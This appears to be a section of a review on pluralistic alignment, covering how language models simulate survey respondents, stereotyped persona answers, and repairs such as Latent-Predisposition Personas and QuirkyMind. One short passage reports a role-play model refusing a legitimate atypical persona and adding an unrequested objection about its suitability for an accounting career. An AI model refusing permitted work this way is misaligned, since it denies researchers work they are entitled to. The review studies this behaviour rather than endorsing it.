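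## Later tests, repairs and the aim of representing many viewpoints

Pluralistic alignment is the aim of building AI systems that serve people with differing values and views. Sorensen and colleagues divided it into three aims in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, used the same three to organise a survey of 70 studies:

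- Overton pluralism means showing the range of views on an issue that people hold or find defensible.
- Steerable pluralism means adopting a specified view or perspective faithfully.
- Distributional pluralism means expressing each view about as often as a given population does.

A model that reverts to stereotype fails at steerable pluralism, because it replaces the view that the prompt specified.

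A related fault undermines distributional pluralism, though a model can have either fault without the other. Suppose 30% of real conservatives favour a path to citizenship, and a researcher has a model answer as a thousand conservatives without specifying their views on immigration. If only 50 favour it, instead of about 300, the simulated population has too few atypical people, even though every answer is consistent with the prompt.

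Researchers have studied Overton pluralism the least. Wu and Bodhwani found four studies that tested it against real people's views, but none of them tested it within a country or social group. A test within a group could show whether a model's account of conservative opinion on immigration includes the views of conservatives who favour a path to citizenship.

### Simulated publics that follow the party line

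The best evidence on distributional pluralism comes from *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026), which compared simulated Americans with real respondents to three surveys. Each simulated person had a real respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, but no stated views on the issues.

Simulated answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers. All three models took one of the surveys, which had 14 questions and 622 real respondents. These are the results for that survey, where 1 matches real people:

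| Measure | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between answers on unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

GPT-6.1-Sol, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, was the most extreme on every measure. However, it answered all 14 questions in one reply, while the other two models answered each question separately. Having its earlier answers in context may have made it more consistent, which could explain some of the difference.

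The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most citizens form opinions issue by issue, and that consistent sets of views are found mainly among the politically engaged. In the publics that Bang and colleagues simulated, almost everyone's views look as consistent as those of highly engaged citizens.

Party labels may matter less when the questions are not about politics. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, eight models took on 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes, and judged moral dilemmas. Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers.

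### Why added randomness is a poor repair

Researchers often try to make simulated people more varied by raising the temperature, telling the model that real people hold mixed views, or adding a backstory. These changes can bring the correlations closer to the human level, but on Qwen they did so mostly by making each simulated person's answers more random.

To detect this, Bang and colleagues measured reliability, the correlation between the same people's answers on two occasions. For a simulated person, it is

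reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + random variance within each person).

If the randomness is independent across questions, and two questions have the same reliability r, then

observed correlation = r × correlation between people's stable opinions.

Suppose the stable opinions of a simulated public correlate at 0.6, twice the human level. Cutting reliability to 0.5 lowers the observed correlation to the human level of 0.3, but only because the simulated people keep changing their minds.

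Most of the real respondents had answered the same questions again ten days later. On Qwen, the simulated people were only 33% to 59% as reliable as the real ones, even with the usual remedies. Real people crossed the scale's midpoint in 8.1% of cases, and simulated people did so in 15% to 18%. A pollster who ran the simulation twice would find changes of opinion that never happened.

Bang and colleagues then made the simulated people answer consistently, and the correlations became too strong again. Their measure of error, the overall difference between the simulated and human correlations, rose from 1.46–1.87 to 2.24–2.54. Two samples of real people differed by 1.10 on the same measure.

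The evidence that the remedies work by adding noise comes mainly from Qwen. Gemma's answers were fairly stable under most remedies, but under all but one, its answers on unrelated issues were still 1.7 to 2.0 times as correlated as real people's. GPT-6.1-Sol's answers were at least as stable as people's with every type of persona.

Telling a model that people hold mixed views lowered the correlations by no more than about 15%, and it made members of the same party *more* alike in every model and survey. The gap between the parties also shrank. The instruction seems to have moved everyone towards similar answers instead of giving each person their own exceptions.

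### Giving each person lasting exceptions

Bang and colleagues' own repair, Latent-Predisposition Personas, writes those exceptions into the prompt. It works in four steps:

1. It randomly gives each person a level of political engagement (25% high, 35% middling and 40% low) and ratings for six values, such as tradition and security.
2. For each issue, it randomly decides whether the person is more liberal than, more conservative than, or about the same as most people who share their politics. Highly engaged people get no exceptions. The middling group is "about the same" on 48% of issues, and the least engaged group on only 19%.
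3. It reads the model's probability for each answer and sharpens the probabilities by raising them to the power 1/0.15, then rescaling. This turns a 60–40 preference between two answers into about 94–6, so the person answers more consistently.
4. It adjusts the answers to match published survey percentages, either for the whole population or for each party.

One example is a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics and is noticeably more conservative on taxes than most other strong Democrats. The exception stays in the prompt, so the persona should give much the same unusual answer when asked again.

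The last step forces the percentages to match, so the match is not evidence that the personas work. The real test is whether each simulated person's answers fit together as a real person's do. At 90% of human reliability, the new personas had the lowest correlation error in all six combinations of the two open models and three surveys, though in one case the lead was weak. On the main survey with Qwen, their error was 1.65, against 2.15 for the best alternative. The error between two human samples was 1.10, so the new personas closed about half of the gap between the best alternative and that level. Replacing the exceptions and values with hobbies and routines gave worse results, so the longer prompt alone does not explain the gain.

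The repair only helps with issues that the prompt names. When the researchers stated exceptions for three of the five issues, the correlation between answers on the other two and the rest was still 1.53 times that of real people, compared with 1.55 times when they stated no exceptions. Qwen did not treat someone who disagrees with their party on climate as more likely to disagree with it on taxes.

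Qwen itself also contributed little, since applying the random exceptions directly to its answer probabilities, without mentioning them in the prompt, worked almost as well (an error of 1.74). On Gemma, mentioning the exceptions in the prompt reduced the error substantially, from 2.46 to 1.70.

On GPT-6.1-Sol, the new personas did best when the researchers adjusted only to the whole population's percentages (2.47 against 3.91, where lower is better), but not when they adjusted to each party's (2.22 against 1.91). The model applied an exception to every question within an issue, which made its answers on the same issue about twice as correlated as real people's.

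This suggests that a recent model can give a stated exception too much weight, whereas the models of 2024 sometimes gave it too little. The result is only weak evidence about steerable pluralism, because the exceptions were relative, such as "somewhat more conservative", and nobody scored whether each answer supported an assigned stance.

### Atypical personas on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 experiment on models released in 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the 9.7-point congruity gap has changed.

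*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) comes close to repeating the earlier test. It gave Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models political personas, including one from the authoritarian left. The models followed the "left" half of that persona much more reliably than the "authoritarian" half, and they gave libertarian answers on social questions. The unusual combination may explain this, but their training may also have discouraged authoritarian positions in general. Larger models followed the personas more clearly overall.

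A model can also refuse an atypical persona. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, one model, apparently the role-play model HER-32B, refused to play the uneducated accountant. Its reply also included the objection that high neuroticism and low agreeableness might not suit "a stable accounting career". The researchers had already removed 856 of 2,000 profiles, including impossible ones such as a five-year-old accountant, but had kept neurotic, disagreeable accountants because such people exist.

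The study gives no refusal rate, so refusals may be rare. Developers can spot and count them more easily than cases where a model replaces the assigned view with a typical one.

### QuirkyMind

Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, tried to repair steering directly. Their method, QuirkyMind, trains small additions to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged:

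1. It represents a person's background and a survey question in two ways. One is the usual word-by-word input. The other is a summary of the overall meaning, which a small network converts into 32 extra input vectors. The summary should stop the persona from fading as a conversation grows.
2. It goes through a series of questions with the respondent's real answers. At each turn, one training step brings the model's internal state closer to the real answer than to the other options. Another adjusts the extra vectors so that the model becomes more likely to write that answer.
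3. It freezes these parts and trains a small set of added weights for two tasks, choosing survey answers and writing free text. This last technique is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA.

The first training step in stage 2 minimises

loss = −log [exp(s(correct answer)) / sum of exp(s(option)) over all options],

where s(option) measures how similar the model's internal state is to a vector for that option. The loss is small only when the correct answer is a much better match than the others.

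Chu and colleagues tested the method on Pew survey data. Averaged over seven topics, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 28.8% to 40.7%, and a Qwen and a Mistral model showed similar gains. On politics alone, Llama's accuracy rose from 13.8% to 48.4%.

There are good reasons to doubt that figure. All three models started at exactly 13.8% on politics, although random guessing would score about 25% on four-option questions like the paper's examples. With a single example answer in the prompt, Llama and Qwen both averaged 30.5%, with a standard deviation of 23.6 points. Two runs at 13.8% and 47.2% would produce exactly those numbers, and 47.2% is also Mistral's final score. This pattern could arise if the models predicted the same answer for nearly everyone and training sometimes switched them to a more popular one, which would raise accuracy without teaching them anything about individual people.

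The paper's appendix also contradicts the headline figure of 48.4%. It lists Llama's final politics accuracy as 17.9% for congruous personas and 12.3% for incongruous ones, so the overall accuracy must fall between those two numbers. If the appendix is right, Llama did not improve on politics.

Across all seven topics, the appendix gives these accuracies:

| Model | Congruous, before → after (%) | Incongruous, before → after (%) | Difference, before → after (points) |
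|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6 → 35.4 | 28.4 → 33.9 | 0.2 → 1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.3 → 39.8 | 27.8 → 36.5 | 1.5 → 3.3 |
| Mistral 3 8B | 28.5 → 40.6 | 26.8 → 38.2 | 1.7 → 2.4 |

Both groups improved, and the gap between them grew slightly, though for Llama and Qwen that increase is small compared with the variation between runs. In 2024, preference training also raised both scores without closing the gap.

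These differences are not comparable with the 2024 congruity gap. Chu and colleagues count a persona as incongruous when the person's answer differs from the group's most common one, which was true of 61% of their cases. The trained models also saw the person's real answers to other questions, while the baseline saw only a short background. That extra information may explain some of the gain, since Lee and colleagues also got better predictions by using a person's other answers to the same survey.

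For free text, Chu and colleagues measured overlap with reference texts and variety of vocabulary. Neither measure shows whether a statement supports the right stance, which was the 2024 study's central question. On a separate set of invented characters, QuirkyMind produced more varied text than plain LoRA fine-tuning but scored higher on exaggeration (0.862 against 0.725), the 2024 study's measure of caricature.

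Even if a repair made every persona faithful, the resulting population might not be realistic. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, the models that best followed assigned personality traits also exaggerated them. Simulated people assigned high and low levels of a trait differed by more than six standard deviations on average, while psychologists call a difference of two "huge". Some exaggeration is unsurprising because the prompts asked for contrasting levels, but the result shows that progress on steerable pluralism does not guarantee progress on distributional pluralism.

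### Polarisation and persuasion

Liu and colleagues fear that stereotyped personas could deepen social divisions. They cite social psychology research that found that people who recognise overlaps between social groups tend to be more tolerant of outsiders. If simulated conservatives rarely favour a path to citizenship, such overlaps are harder to see. The researchers also worry that models tuned towards one set of values will be less useful to people around the world with different values.

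The 2024 experiment did not measure effects on readers, so the link to polarisation is speculative. The harm is easier to see if someone uses a simulated public in place of a poll. In Bang and colleagues' tests, the simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one before any correction. A journalist who relied on those answers would overstate how divided the country is.

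Liu and colleagues acknowledge that better steering could also help people generate misinformation or target users with persuasive messages. Atypical personas might be especially useful for persuasion, because conservatives, for example, may give more weight to an argument for a path to citizenship when it seems to come from another conservative.

Bang and colleagues warn that simulated publics could also help someone test manipulative messages on a large scale. For now, such tests would greatly overestimate the messages' effects. News-style framing of an issue shifted real people's answers by 0.10 standard deviations on average, but shifted the answers of Qwen's ordinary personas by 0.64 and its repaired personas by at least 0.39. The simulations reproduced the pattern of effects across topics fairly well, so they might still help someone choose between messages. More realistic simulated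 publics would be more useful to both honest researchers and manipulators.

These risks do not apply equally to all three aims. A model can describe the range of views on an issue without speaking as anyone, and it can estimate how common each view is without playing each respondent. Steerable pluralism is harder to separate from misuse because it requires the ability to write convincingly from an unusual person's point of view.
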